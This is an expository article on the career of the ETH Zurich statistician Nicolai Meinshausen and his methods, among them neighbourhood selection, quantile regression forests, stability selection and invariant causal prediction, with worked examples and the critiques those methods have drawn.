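# Nicolai Meinshausen: career and work in statistics, causality and robustness

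## Education, posts and honours

Nicolai Meinshausen, born in 1976, is a statistician and full professor at ETH Zurich. Much of his work starts from regression, which fits a formula to predict an outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease, from other measurements, called predictors. His early papers dealt with regression and related problems when there are far more predictors than observations. From about 2013 he turned to the problem that a formula can predict well in the data at hand but be wrong about causes, and so fail when someone changes something. He has also co-written climate research, including a widely known estimate of how much carbon dioxide the world could emit and still have a good chance of staying below 2 °C of warming.

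### From physics to a chair in statistics

Meinshausen began as a physics student. In *It is really a unique field as it opens so many possibilities* (Oliver, 2016), an interview for the website Statistics Views, he explained that he moved away from physics because most sub-disciplines seemed to get narrower the further one went, while statistics continued to combine mathematics, computing and work with other sciences.

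His first statistical paper at ETH was about valuing options that the holder can exercise several times. He wrote it with B. M. Hambly in December 2002, according to *Research Reports of Seminar für Statistik ETH*, the publication list of ETH Zurich's statistics institute. An option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something at a price fixed in advance. Using one of several such rights leaves one fewer for later, so the contract's value depends on how well the holder times each use. The report used Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random futures and averages over them.

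Within half a year he was writing with Peter Bühlmann, a statistician at ETH, on a new subject. Two of his 2004 reports concern multiple testing, the problem of running many statistical tests at once. A researcher who tests 3,000 genes for a link with a disease, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, should expect about 150 false alarms if none of the genes is linked to it.

A third report from 2004, again with Bühlmann, dealt with high-dimensional data, which have more measured variables than observations. The lecture slides *High-dimensional data analysis* (Meinshausen, 2014) use a well-known leukaemia study as the standard example, with more than 3,000 gene measurements for each of 72 patients. Ordinary regression fails on such data because infinitely many formulas with 3,000 coefficients can fit the 72 patients perfectly, and most of them are useless for new patients.

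The Lasso is a regression method that gets around this by charging a price for every coefficient. It looks for the coefficients that make

(sum of squared prediction errors) + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients)

as small as possible, where λ is a number that the analyst chooses. The second term pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and what remains is a short list of predictors. A larger λ generally gives a shorter list. In the 2004 report Meinshausen and Bühlmann used the Lasso to work out which variables in a large network have direct links to one another, a method they called neighbourhood selection.

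He received his doctorate from ETH in 2005. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Nicolai Felix Meinshausen* lists Bühlmann and Hans-Rudolf Künsch as his advisers. He then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, before moving to Oxford, where he became Professor of Statistics.

In September 2012 the ETH Board, which oversees Switzerland's federal institutes of technology, appointed him Full Professor of Statistics at ETH Zurich, and he took up the post in 2013. In its announcement, *Professors appointed at the two Federal Institutes of Technology* (2012), the board called him one of the leading statisticians of his generation. Such notices are usually generous, and this one uses nearly the same phrase for a climate scientist, but it is informative that the board chose his contributions to climate science as its example of his work.

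He has stayed in Zurich since. A staff page of ETH Zurich's statistics institute lists him as full professor in the Department of Mathematics and deputy head of the institute. In 2026, Stanford's statistics department still gave ETH Zurich as his affiliation.

### Collaborators and students

Bühlmann, Meinshausen's adviser, became his long-term co-author. In the slides for his talk *The Statistics-“Machine” in Data Science*, Bühlmann named two main collaborators, Meinshausen and Sara van de Geer, also a statistician at ETH. Britain's Royal Statistical Society cited two papers as its reasons for awarding Bühlmann the Guy Medal in Silver, and Meinshausen co-wrote both (*RSS announces recipients of 2018 honours*, 2018). One was the 2010 paper on stability selection, a general way to improve methods for selecting variables. The other was a 2016 paper on finding causes, which the two wrote with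 Jonas Peters.

Peters had written his 2012 doctoral thesis at ETH, *Restricted structural equation models for causal inference*, on the same broad subject. He later moved to the University of Copenhagen. In 2019 he won the society's Guy Medal in Bronze, and the citation, quoted in the university's *Bronze Medal to Jonas Peters from the Royal Statistical Society*, also includes the 2016 paper. The paper thus counted towards medals for two of its three authors, which makes it hard to separate Meinshausen's share of this work from the others'.

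The 2016 paper relies on the distinction between prediction and causation. Suppose gene A's activity predicts gene B's, but only because both respond to gene C. A regression of B on A will predict well as long as nobody intervenes in the cell. If a laboratory switches gene A off, the prediction fails because B's activity does not change.

Switching the gene off is an intervention, a change imposed on a variable from outside. A causal model describes how each variable arises from its direct causes, so it also gives the result of an intervention. If nobody has measured gene C, it is a hidden confounder, an unmeasured variable that affects both a predictor and the outcome. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed looking for causes by comparing environments, which are settings, such as two laboratories or experimental conditions, where researchers record the same variables. They searched for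 relationships that are the same in every environment, a property called invariance.

Two doctoral students, Christina Heinze (later Heinze-Deml) and Dominik Rothenhäusler, were part of this work early on. In the preview of a 2015 lecture, *Causal discovery with confidence using invariance principles*, Meinshausen credited the results jointly to them, Bühlmann and Peters. Both students finished their doctorates in 2018. Heinze-Deml thanked Meinshausen as her supervisor in her thesis, *Computational Causality and Learning from Partitioned Data* (2018), and Peters was her co-examiner.

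Meinshausen and Bühlmann jointly supervised Rothenhäusler, according to the Immigration Policy Lab's *Dominik Rothenhäusler*. Rothenhäusler then did postdoctoral work at Berkeley with Bin Yu, Jas Sekhon and Peter Bickel before joining the faculty at Stanford. Meinshausen had told Oliver that Yu, Bickel, Bühlmann, John Rice and Steffen Lauritzen influenced his own career.

The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Meinshausen as adviser to 24 doctoral students between 2012 and 2024, three at Oxford and the rest at ETH. The total includes students he supervised jointly, such as Rothenhäusler.

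### Climate research

By 2009 more than 100 countries had adopted the goal of keeping global warming to 2 °C or less above pre-industrial temperatures, but the emissions that goal allowed were poorly known because the carbon cycle and the climate's response were both uncertain. Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues (2009) estimated the chance of exceeding 2 °C during the century at different levels of emissions in *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2°C*, published in *Nature* with the climate scientist Malte Meinshausen as first author. If the world emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050, the chance would be 25%, and at 1,440 billion tonnes it would be 50%. The world had already emitted 234 billion tonnes from 2000 to 2006, and at that average rate the rest of the smaller amount would last about 23 years, until roughly the end of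 2029. Staying within it also meant burning less than half of the oil, gas and coal that was then known and worth extracting. The researchers estimated a 12% to 45% chance of exceeding 2 °C if global emissions were halved by 2050, as G8 leaders were then discussing. *On the way to phasing out emissions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, illustrated the 25% risk with a larger cut, which put greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 about 70% below their 1990 level.

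In a later paper, *Climate change now detectable from any single day of weather*, Sippel, Meinshausen and colleagues (2020) used climate models to learn how the global pattern of weather on one day relates to that year's average global temperature. They then applied this relationship to observations and tested whether natural variability alone could explain the result. From a single day, they could estimate the yearly average with a typical error of 0.09 °C. They could detect climate change from the global weather map alone for every day since early 2012, and back to 1999 with a whole year of data. The finding concerns the globe as a whole. Weather in any one place is far noisier, and the change takes decades to show there.

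### Honours

Meinshausen's earliest major award in the public record is the Royal Statistical Society's Guy Medal in Bronze for 2011, recorded in the society's *List of previous winners*. The society judges candidates by what could be expected at their career stage. In its current rules, *Guy Medals in Bronze*, it asks for innovative work that has made an important contribution to statistics.

On 10 August 2015, Meinshausen gave an Institute of Mathematical Statistics (IMS) Medallion Lecture at the Joint Statistical Meetings in Seattle. He chose to speak on causal inference, which he had taken up only recently. In the preview of the lecture, he wrote that he was not sure why he had received the honour, but was fairly sure it was not for his rhetoric or his work on the lecture's topic. The IMS elected him a fellow in 2016, citing his contributions to high-dimensional and computational statistics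 and to causal inference, as well as his climate research (IMS, 2016).

In 2016 he also received his most prominent honour, the Presidents' Award of the Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies (COPSS). People in the field sometimes compare the award to a Nobel Prize. COPSS (2016) praised his "fundamental and ingenious contributions" to many subjects, including variable selection, multiple testing, graphical models (networks that show which variables have direct links), machine learning and causal inference from heterogeneous data. Most of these subjects belong to the work he had begun in Zurich in 2003 and 2004. The paper on causes with Peters and Bühlmann came out only in the year of the award.

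Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen, Bühlmann and Peters received a Frontiers of Science Award in 2026 for their 2021 paper on anchor regression. The method aims to make predictions that hold up under certain distribution shifts, which are differences between the data used to fit a model and the data it is later applied to. A hospital faces this problem when it uses a diagnostic model built on another hospital's patients.

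According to Stanford Statistics' *Candès, Rothenhäusler among 2026 Frontiers of Science Award honorees* (2026), the International Congress for Basic Science gives the award to papers from the past ten years with outstanding scholarly value and originality, and it chose 118 across mathematics, physics, and information sciences and engineering. The prize is less selective than the COPSS award, which had a single winner in 2016 and honoured a body of work rather than one paper.

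### Remarks on statistics and machine learning

Meinshausen's public remarks on his profession come mostly from two interviews in 2016. In the first, *Interview with COPSS award winner Nicolai Meinshausen*, Leek (2016) asked whether he was a statistician, a data scientist, a machine learner or something else. He replied that he was perhaps all of them, but would choose statistician if forced to pick one, and that he hoped the distinctions would soon stop mattering much. He advised young statisticians to read widely in neighbouring fields and get involved in scientific collaborations, which had helped him a lot.

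He was modest about what statisticians could add to climate research. He told Leek that physicists already know most of the statistics they need, and that biology may have more use for outside help. He saw this as an advantage, because a statistician working with physicists gets only the hard problems and doesn't have to calculate routine tests.

Meinshausen told Oliver that teaching and consulting had reminded him that simplicity is worth more than one would think in a pure research environment. Oliver also mentioned an MIT researcher who was more interested in computers that help people do their work better than in computers that replace them. Meinshausen said he had been aware of this division in machine learning for some time. He said it is not always easy to predict which side an idea will end up on, but researchers can at least try to put their energy into "enabling people".

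He gave speed as an example. If a method runs faster, the analyst can look at the results and rerun it more often, and so plays a larger part in the analysis. His group was working on a problem of this type at the time, finding interactions between variables in very large datasets. Variables interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. With 10,000 variables there are about 50 million pairs to check, and doubling the number of variables roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The group wanted a method whose running time would grow more slowly than that.

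## Methods for high-dimensional data, 2003 to 2010

An analyst with thousands of variables and few observations can nearly always find something that looks like a pattern. Much of Meinshausen's early work is about how many such findings are false and which would turn up again in new data.

### False discoveries among thousands of tests

A common way to handle the multiple testing problem is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. A rate of 5% is an average over many hypothetical studies, so the share of reported genes that are wrong in any one study can be far from one in twenty. For example, the average is 5% if nineteen studies have no false discoveries and a twentieth has only false ones. Such bunching is a real risk in gene data, because genes often act together and a fluke in one tends to show up in others.

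In *Discoveries at Risk* (2003), Meinshausen and Bühlmann warned that the true share of false discoveries is often much larger than the false discovery rate suggests. Their alternative still let researchers accept a certain fraction of false discoveries, but tightly limited the risk of underestimating that fraction. This often reduced power, the ability to detect real effects, somewhat. At low error rates, however, their method could offer both tighter control and more power, a result they called surprising.

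They also developed ways to bound the number of real effects without identifying them. *Upper bounds for the number of true null hypotheses* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2004) shows how to bound the number of tests with no real effect. For example, if the bound for 3,000 genes is 2,800 at 95% confidence, then we can be 95% confident that at least 200 of the genes are linked to a disease. *Lower bounds for the number of false null hypotheses for multiple testing* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2005) gives a lower bound on the number of real associations. Both results hold even if the tests depend on one another in unknown ways, as they usually do with genes.

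### Neighbourhood selection

Variables can be associated without being directly linked, so counting real associations does not show which links are direct. Two genes that both respond to a third, for example, are correlated, but once the third gene's activity is known, neither gives further information about the other. A network of direct links should therefore join two variables only if they remain related after accounting for all the others. If the variables jointly follow a normal distribution, these links correspond exactly to the non-zero entries in the inverse of the covariance matrix, the table of how the variables vary together.

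Searching through whole networks to find the links quickly becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. Ten variables already allow about 35 trillion networks. In *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) split the problem into one regression per variable. They used the Lasso to predict each variable from all the others and took the predictors with non-zero coefficients as its neighbours. With ten variables, each has only 512 possible sets of neighbours.

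This gives two answers for each pair of genes, which can disagree because the regression for gene A may include gene B while the regression for B leaves out A. A cautious analyst links two genes only if each appears in the other's regression, while a less cautious one links them if either does. In their experience the two rules gave similar networks.

They proved that the method is consistent, meaning that the probability of recovering exactly the right network approaches 1 as the number of observations grows. This holds even if the number of variables grows as any fixed power of the number of observations, provided that each variable has relatively few neighbours and the true links are not too weak.

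The proof also assumes a condition called neighbourhood stability. For a variable a and a variable b outside its true neighbourhood, the condition involves regressing b on a's neighbours and adding up the coefficients. A neighbour's coefficient has its sign flipped before the sum if that neighbour has a negative coefficient in the regression for a. The total must be below 1 in absolute value for every such b. Roughly, no outside variable can be too good a substitute for the true neighbours combined. If the total exceeds 1 in absolute value for some b, the probability that the estimated neighbourhood has no false members goes to zero as the sample grows.

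This condition seemed very weak to Meinshausen and Bühlmann, and it does hold automatically in networks without loops. Three years later, in the lecture *Statistics for high-dimensional data*, Bühlmann (2009) called it restrictive and said it cannot be checked in practice. His later judgement seems more accurate for gene data, where strong correlations are common.

Choosing the penalty λ is another difficulty. Analysts usually choose it by cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and keeps the value that best predicts the rest. Meinshausen and Bühlmann showed that this is the wrong criterion for finding links. In their example, all variables are independent except for one linked pair. As the numbers of observations and variables grow, the penalty that predicts best gives the wrong neighbourhood with probability approaching 1. The Lasso shrinks true coefficients along with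 false ones, so good prediction requires a small penalty that leaves the true ones nearly intact. But a small penalty also includes noise variables in the model, and their tiny coefficients barely harm prediction but add false links to the network.

They recommended a larger penalty, with a formula that limits the chance of joining two unconnected parts of the network. In a simulation with 1,000 variables and 600 observations, the method found 1,109 of the 1,747 true links and added two false ones, out of nearly 500,000 possible pairs. With 30 variables and 40 observations, the cautious rule found an average of 14.1 true links before making an error, while the traditional step-by-step search found 0.6. These networks suited the method, since no variable had more than four neighbours and all links started out equally strong.

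Researchers still use and extend neighbourhood selection. *LARGE* (2026) describes it as one of the earliest penalised methods for such networks, and notes that many analysts use the graphical Lasso when they want the entire inverse covariance matrix as well as the pattern of links. *Prior-informed conditional Gaussian graphical models* (2026) builds on neighbourhood selection to reconstruct protein networks, and *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* (2026) adapts it to data from several conditions. *Local graph estimation with pathwise false discovery control* (2025) says the method provides no error control of any kind. That is a little harsh, given the 2006 limit on joining unconnected parts, but fair for individual links.

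### Quantile regression forests

In the same year Meinshausen published a method to address a different limitation of standard regression, which predicts an average but not the spread around it. Someone planning for tomorrow's ozone pollution may care less about the expected level than about a level pollution will almost certainly stay below.

His starting point was the random forest, a prediction method that the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. A forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the training data into small groups, called leaves, by a series of questions about the predictors, such as whether the temperature is above 25 °C. The trees differ because each uses a random resample of the data and only a random subset of the predictors at each split. The forest predicts the outcome for a new case x by averaging the training outcomes in x's leaf in each tree, then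 averaging these results over all the trees.

A random forest's prediction at x is a weighted average of all the training outcomes. In a single tree, the training points that share a leaf with x get equal weights that add up to 1, and all other points get zero. Averaging over the trees gives each training point i a weight w_i(x), which is large if the point often lands in the same leaf as x.

Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, used these weights to estimate the whole range of likely outcomes:

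estimated probability that the outcome is at most y = sum of w_i(x) over all training points with outcomes of at most y

Suppose five past days had ozone readings of 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40, and their weights for tomorrow are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An ordinary forest predicts the weighted average, 17.1. The weights for readings of 15 or less add up to 0.7, so the estimated chance of such a reading is 70%. The estimated cumulative probability reaches 10% at 10 and 90% at 20, so an 80% prediction interval runs from 10 to 20. A 95% interval uses the points where it reaches 2.5% and 97.5%.

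The width of the interval depends on the case. In real ozone data, Meinshausen found that some days were five times more predictable than others.

He compared the method with two linear and three tree-based ways of estimating quantiles on five datasets, which included Boston house prices and the working time needed to buy a Big Mac in 69 cities. None of the other methods did significantly better on any dataset, and several did significantly worse. Linear regression with interaction terms came surprisingly close for quantiles near the middle, but usually did less well at the extremes. The forests also performed well when he added a shuffled copy of every predictor as noise.

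The 95% intervals did not contain exactly 95% of the values. In the Boston data, 10 of 506 values fell outside their intervals, when about 25 would be expected. In data on fuel use in the 50 American states and Washington, DC, about 10% fell outside. That is only five misses, but the method does not guarantee 95% coverage in a finite sample. Meinshausen proved that the estimated distribution approaches the true one as the data grow. He acknowledged that the proof gives no speed of convergence and applies equally to a single tree, which in practice performs much worse than a forest.

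The method became widely used, partly because the software was free from the start. Meinshausen still maintains the R package, and version 1.4-0 was released in July 2026 (Meinshausen and Michel, 2026, *Quantile Regression Forests*). The package simplifies the 2006 algorithm by storing one randomly chosen observation per leaf of each tree instead of all of them, according to Meinshausen and Heinze's manual, *Package {quantregForest}*. A Python version also exists. The American property website Zillow applies it to Californian house prices in *Quantile Regression Forests Prediction Intervals*, using a chart modelled on one from the 2006 paper.

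Recent research often uses quantile regression forests as a standard tool or a baseline. *Interval Prediction of Annual Average Daily Traffic on Local Roads* (2025) calls the method a foundational contribution and applies it to traffic volumes. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) includes it in a study of how well prediction intervals work for particular kinds of cases rather than on average. *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals* (2025) compares untuned quantile regression forests with forests tuned to estimate quantiles. High coverage alone is weak evidence of a good method in such comparisons because, as *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025) points out, it can be achieved by widening the intervals.

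### Stability selection

Neighbourhood selection had left analysts without a good way to choose the Lasso penalty, and this affected analyses of real data. Bühlmann described a search for motifs, short DNA patterns, to which a certain protein binds. The data covered 195 candidate motifs and 287 stretches of DNA. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the Lasso selected 26 motifs. When he repeated the analysis on random halves of the data, only two of the 26 were selected reliably, and one of those was a known binding site.

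*Stability Selection*, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann circulated in 2008 and published in a journal in 2010, describes a way to find variables that are selected consistently across random subsamples of the data. The analyst draws a random half of the observations, runs the Lasso or another selection method on it, and records which variables are selected. After about 100 runs, the analyst keeps the variables selected in at least a share π of them, with π typically between 0.6 and 0.9. Each run can use a range of penalties, and a variable counts as stable if it reaches the threshold at any one penalty. With more variables than observations, the procedure takes about three times as much computing as tenfold cross-validation.

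The method comes with a limit on the number of mistakes. If V is the number of falsely selected variables, q the average number of variables selected per run and p the total number of variables, then the expected value of V satisfies

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 1,000 variables, an average of 20 selected per run and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 400 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5. The final list therefore contains at most 0.5 false variables on average, whatever the noise level.

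If the method does no worse than guessing and treats all noise variables alike, it selects a given noise variable in a run with probability at most 20/1,000, or 2%. If the data are split into two halves that share no observations, it selects that variable in both with probability at most 2% × 2%, or 0.04%. A variable selected in 90% of all random halves is missing from only 10% of them, so it must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of the splits. Because a noise variable is selected in both halves of at most 0.04% of splits on average, the chance that it reaches 80% is at most 0.04% / 0.8, or 0.05%. Over 1,000 variables, this adds up to at most 0.5 false selections on average.

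Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on a vitamin producer's data, which had 4,088 gene measurements for each of 115 samples of a bacterium that makes riboflavin (vitamin B2). So that they could identify false selections, they scrambled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which broke any connection between the scrambled genes and riboflavin production. The six were among the 200 genes most strongly associated with production. Three of the six stood out in the ordinary Lasso results, and 14 scrambled genes were selected when cross-validation was used. With stability selection, at least four of the six stood out.

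They also varied the penalty on each gene at random from run to run, a version they called the randomised Lasso, and all six unscrambled genes then ranked above every scrambled one. Random penalties help because a noise variable that is selected for its resemblance to a combination of true variables drops out under some of the penalties, while a strong true variable remains selected. They proved that the randomised Lasso can find the right variables even where neighbourhood stability fails, under a condition that is typically much weaker.

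The weak point of the error bound is its assumption that the method treats all noise variables alike. This assumption, called exchangeability, means that swapping the labels of noise variables does not change the probabilities of selection. In real data, the method selects a useless gene that is correlated with a useful one more often than other useless genes. Meinshausen and Bühlmann conceded that the assumption was perhaps stronger than one would wish. They tested the bound on two datasets with real predictors and simulated outcomes, where the assumption probably fails, and the number of false selections still stayed close to the intended limit of 2.5. This does not guarantee similar results on other datasets.

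In *Variable selection with error control* (2011; journal version 2013), Shah and Samworth called the assumption very strong. They also noted that the original proof covers only an average over every possible half of the data. With just 15 observations, there are already 6,435 ways to choose seven. They instead drew the halves in pairs with no observations in common. A similar bound then holds for any number of pairs, even one, with no assumptions about the noise variables or the quality of the selection method.

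In exchange, the bound limits the number of selected variables that the original method would rarely pick, instead of the number of selected noise variables. If a useless gene is picked often because it closely tracks a useful one, the bound does not count it as an error. Shah and Samworth defended this by arguing, correctly, that stability selection can only be as good as the method it repeats, but a biologist looking for causes of a disease would still want to know about such genes.

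They also showed that the original bound is often needlessly cautious. Under mild assumptions about the shape of the distribution of selection frequencies, they could lower the threshold and keep more variables at the same error limit. In data on 1,908 genes from 62 colon tissue samples, the original bound kept 1.1 genes on average, and a classifier using them mislabelled 21.7% of new samples. The sharper bound kept 5.1 genes on average, and the classifier mislabelled 15.8%.

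Current work on stability selection is largely about correlated variables. If two genes are near copies of each other, the Lasso may pick one in some runs and the other in the rest, so neither reaches the threshold even though one of them matters. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) adapts the method to such data, with an error bound that reduces to the earlier ones when the predictors are uncorrelated. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) adds random noise to the predictors to address the selection of irrelevant variables due to correlation, and extends Shah and Samworth's theorem to this case. As *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) notes, the original version still has the advantage of allowing a whole set of penalties, while Shah and Samworth's stronger guarantees apply to a single one.

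Meinshausen and Bühlmann also worked with Lukas Meier on a way to get p-values without exchangeability. The basic procedure selects variables on half of the data and tests them on the other half. Bühlmann called the result of a single split a "P-value lottery", because the same motif could look convincing or worthless depending on the split. They therefore repeat the split many times and combine the p-values, for example by doubling their median. In the motif data, one motif remained significant, with a p-value of 0.0059. The method requires the variables selected on the first half to include all the relevant ones with high probability, which generally means that their effects cannot be too small, though Meinshausen described it in 2014 as quite robust in practice. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) discusses this 2009 method and follows a similar strategy,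 combining many runs of a selection procedure into one list with a limit on the false discovery rate.

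## Finding causes from changing conditions, 2013 to 2016

Stability selection tests whether a finding recurs in random halves of one dataset, but not whether it would hold in data from another period or laboratory, where the relationship itself may differ. Meinshausen and Bühlmann worked on this problem next, first for prediction and then, with Peters, for finding causes.

### Effects common to all the data

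Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, tried to forecast the euro-dollar exchange rate one minute ahead. Their 60 predictors were the last five minutes of price changes in twelve financial instruments. The formula fitted by ordinary regression worked well only in the early part of the data and did much worse on later data not used in the fit, even though there were more than half a million observations for estimating 60 coefficients.

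Ordinary regression finds the coefficients that explain the most variance on average, whereas maximin effects are the coefficients that explain the most variance in whichever group of observations they explain worst. When Meinshausen and Bühlmann split the exchange-rate data into three consecutive blocks and computed maximin effects, the forecasts were less accurate at the start but much steadier, and they still worked on the later data.

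In a simpler example from the paper, the first of two unrelated predictors always has a coefficient of 1, while the second's varies evenly between −4 and 6. Ordinary regression gives both a coefficient of 1, the average for each. If each predictor has variance 1, these coefficients explain a variance of 2 on average, but the amount ranges from 12 down to −8, which is far worse than using no predictors. The maximin effects are 1 and 0, and they explain a variance of exactly 1 in every case.

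If each group's coefficients are a point on a chart and a rubber band encloses all the points, the maximin effects are the place inside the band closest to zero (with distance adjusted for the predictors' variances and correlations). If zero lies inside the band, the maximin effects are all zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treated this as a warning that a formula fitted to the pooled data may predict in the wrong direction for some groups.

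*Magging* (Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2014) offered a quick way to estimate maximin effects by fitting each group separately and changing how the results are averaged. *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2015) added confidence regions for these effects.

However, an effect common to all groups may not be causal, because a hidden confounder that acts the same way in every group creates the same association in each.

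In the preview of his 2015 Medallion Lecture, Meinshausen explained how differences between groups could help identify causes. Statisticians already knew that a causal model predicts equally well in every environment, whether people only observe the predictors or intervene on them. He wanted to search for all the models that are invariant in this way, since the causal model has to be one of them. Differences between laboratories, usually a nuisance, would then be useful.

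### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure, which they had first circulated in January 2015:

1. Take every possible set of predictors, including the empty set, and test whether the outcome has the same relationship to that set in every environment. In the linear version, this means the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
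2. Keep every set that passes.
3. Report only the variables that appear in all of the kept sets.

Suppose that X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, with Y = X1 + noise and X2 = Y + noise. Both noises have variance 1. The variance of X1 is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. With unlimited data, the four possible sets give these results:

| Predictors of Y | First environment | Second environment | Result |
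|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 5 | Fails |
| X1 | Slope 1, error variance 1 | Slope 1, error variance 1 | Passes |
| X2 | Slope 2/3 | Slope 5/6 | Fails |
| X1 and X2 | Slopes 1/2 and 1/2, error variance 1/2 | Slopes 1/2 and 1/2, error variance 1/2 | Passes |

Only X1 is in both sets that pass, so the method selects X1. The most accurate prediction of Y would also use X2, although changing X2 does not affect Y. If the variance of X1 were 1 in both environments, all four sets would pass, including the empty one, and the method would select nothing.

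The procedure assumes that some set of predictors, S\*, has the same coefficients in every environment, and that the remaining noise has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of those predictors. In a linear causal model, the direct causes of the outcome form such a set if there are no interventions on the outcome itself and no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its direct causes. The other variables may change in any way, and the analyst doesn't need to know where the interventions took place.

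The guarantee follows in two steps. Suppose each test wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most α, for example 5%. Then S\* is among the kept sets with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it is, every reported variable belongs to S\*, because a reported variable has to be in all the kept sets. Therefore

P(all reported variables are in S\*) ≥ 1 − α

The method does not need to correct for the huge number of tests, because only the test of S\* has to come out right. If the other tests are weak and accept too many sets, the list of reported variables can only get shorter.

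Peters and his co-authors checked this in 100 simulated scenarios. Their method kept the chance of reporting any false cause at or below 5%, while for every competing method that chance reached 40% or more in some scenarios. But their method was best at finding exactly the right set of causes in only 23 scenarios, compared with 54 for a method that relies on noise not being normally distributed.

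The direct causes are usually not the only invariant set, as the pair X1 and X2 shows. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the environments, they are the only minimal invariant set, meaning that no variable can be dropped without losing invariance. In the paper's simulation with eight predictors and 1,000 observations, larger sets containing all the direct causes also passed the test, as expected from the theory.

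When the authors read their paper to the Royal Statistical Society in May 2016, the Cambridge statistician Philip Dawid raised a related problem. The available environments may fit a direct cause and an earlier, indirect one equally well, and an invariance found in them may disappear in a new environment. In reply, Peters and colleagues generalised the guarantee. If a set of variables satisfies the assumption in every environment of a larger collection that includes the observed ones, then with probability at least 1 − α that set contains all the reported variables. This deals with the ambiguity, but the analyst still has to assume that the way the outcome arises will not change in future.

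### Gene deletions in yeast

The main test on real data used measurements of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. Peters and his co-authors treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as another. To keep the test fair, they divided the strains into three groups and predicted a gene's effects without using the group that included the strain lacking that gene. They then checked the prediction against that strain, and counted it as correct if the target gene's activity fell in the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast.

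The method made eight predictions that could be checked, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time. Of their eight strongest predictions, two rival methods that estimate causal networks each got two right. Ranking genes by correlation got one of eight right using the ordinary samples and two using all the data.

Six correct predictions out of eight is far better than chance, but eight is a small sample and the result depended on the settings. With a looser requirement for how well the model had to fit, nine of 21 predictions were correct. The method also missed nearly all the effects. The experiment covers about nine million pairs of a deleted gene and a possible target, and 9.2% of them, more than 800,000, would count as effects. The method missed some of these because of shortcuts to save computing time, such as considering only ten candidate causes per gene.

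Meinshausen and five co-authors described further yeast tests in *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (2016) and suggested that such methods could help biologists choose which genes to delete next. This seems a sensible use, since a short list of likely causes is valuable when each experiment is expensive and can expose a mistake in the list.

A second application was less convincing. Using data on 4,739 American school pupils, the authors looked for causes of getting a university degree, treating living near a college and living far from one as two environments. They found effects of test scores and of having a father without a degree. Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard called the effect of test scores "hardly surprising" and challenged researchers to find a use in social science with results that were neither trivial nor absurd. The authors welcomed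 the challenge. They left open whether the data were too poor, the questions were badly posed, or there was nothing interesting to learn. Debopam Bhattacharya and Oliver Linton of Cambridge objected, more basically, that labour economists usually assume distance affects whether people go to college, in which case the environments act directly on the outcome.

### Low power and nonlinear relationships

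The method often reports nothing when predictors are strongly correlated. As in stability selection, two such predictors can substitute for each other, so that neither is in every set the method keeps. In a small simulation for the 2016 discussion, Wenliang Pan and Canhong Wen found that the method detected fewer true causes as the correlation rose.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) recovered some of this lost information. Suppose only two sets pass, infant mortality with income and under-five mortality with income. The original method identifies only income as a cause. The newer method also shows that at least one of the two mortality rates must be a cause.

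They mainly aimed to drop the assumption of straight-line relationships. If the true relationship is curved, a straight line fitted in each environment can have a different slope because the predictors cover a different range. The test may then reject the true causes, and the guarantee can fail. They compared several nonlinear tests, and one simple approach worked well in a wide variety of simulations. It fits a flexible model to the pooled data and tests whether the distribution of the model's errors differs between environments. Low power was still a problem when the outcome had more than two direct causes. They also noted that no known useful test stays within its stated error rate for every possible nonlinear relationship.

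As an example, they analyzed national fertility rates, with nine possible causes and the continents as environments. The analysis pointed to child mortality as a key cause, in agreement with earlier research on Iran. They acknowledged that the data might lack important variables and that using continents as environments was debatable.

In *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) confirmed the 2016 method's low power and pointed out that its tests on regression errors can miss changes in the coefficients. Their test, for linear models, requires both the coefficients and the average squared error to be the same in every environment. In simulations and on data from a controlled physical system, it found more true causes than the 2016 method while still limiting false ones.

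### Interventions on the outcome

The guarantee does not cover interventions on the outcome. If one environment contains such an intervention, usually no set passes and the method returns nothing. Niels Richard Hansen of the University of Copenhagen objected that a single bad environment could therefore keep the method from finding a model that was very nearly invariant. The 2016 paper offers a partial remedy for analysts who can put an upper limit on the number of bad environments. They accept a set if it passes with up to that many environments left out.

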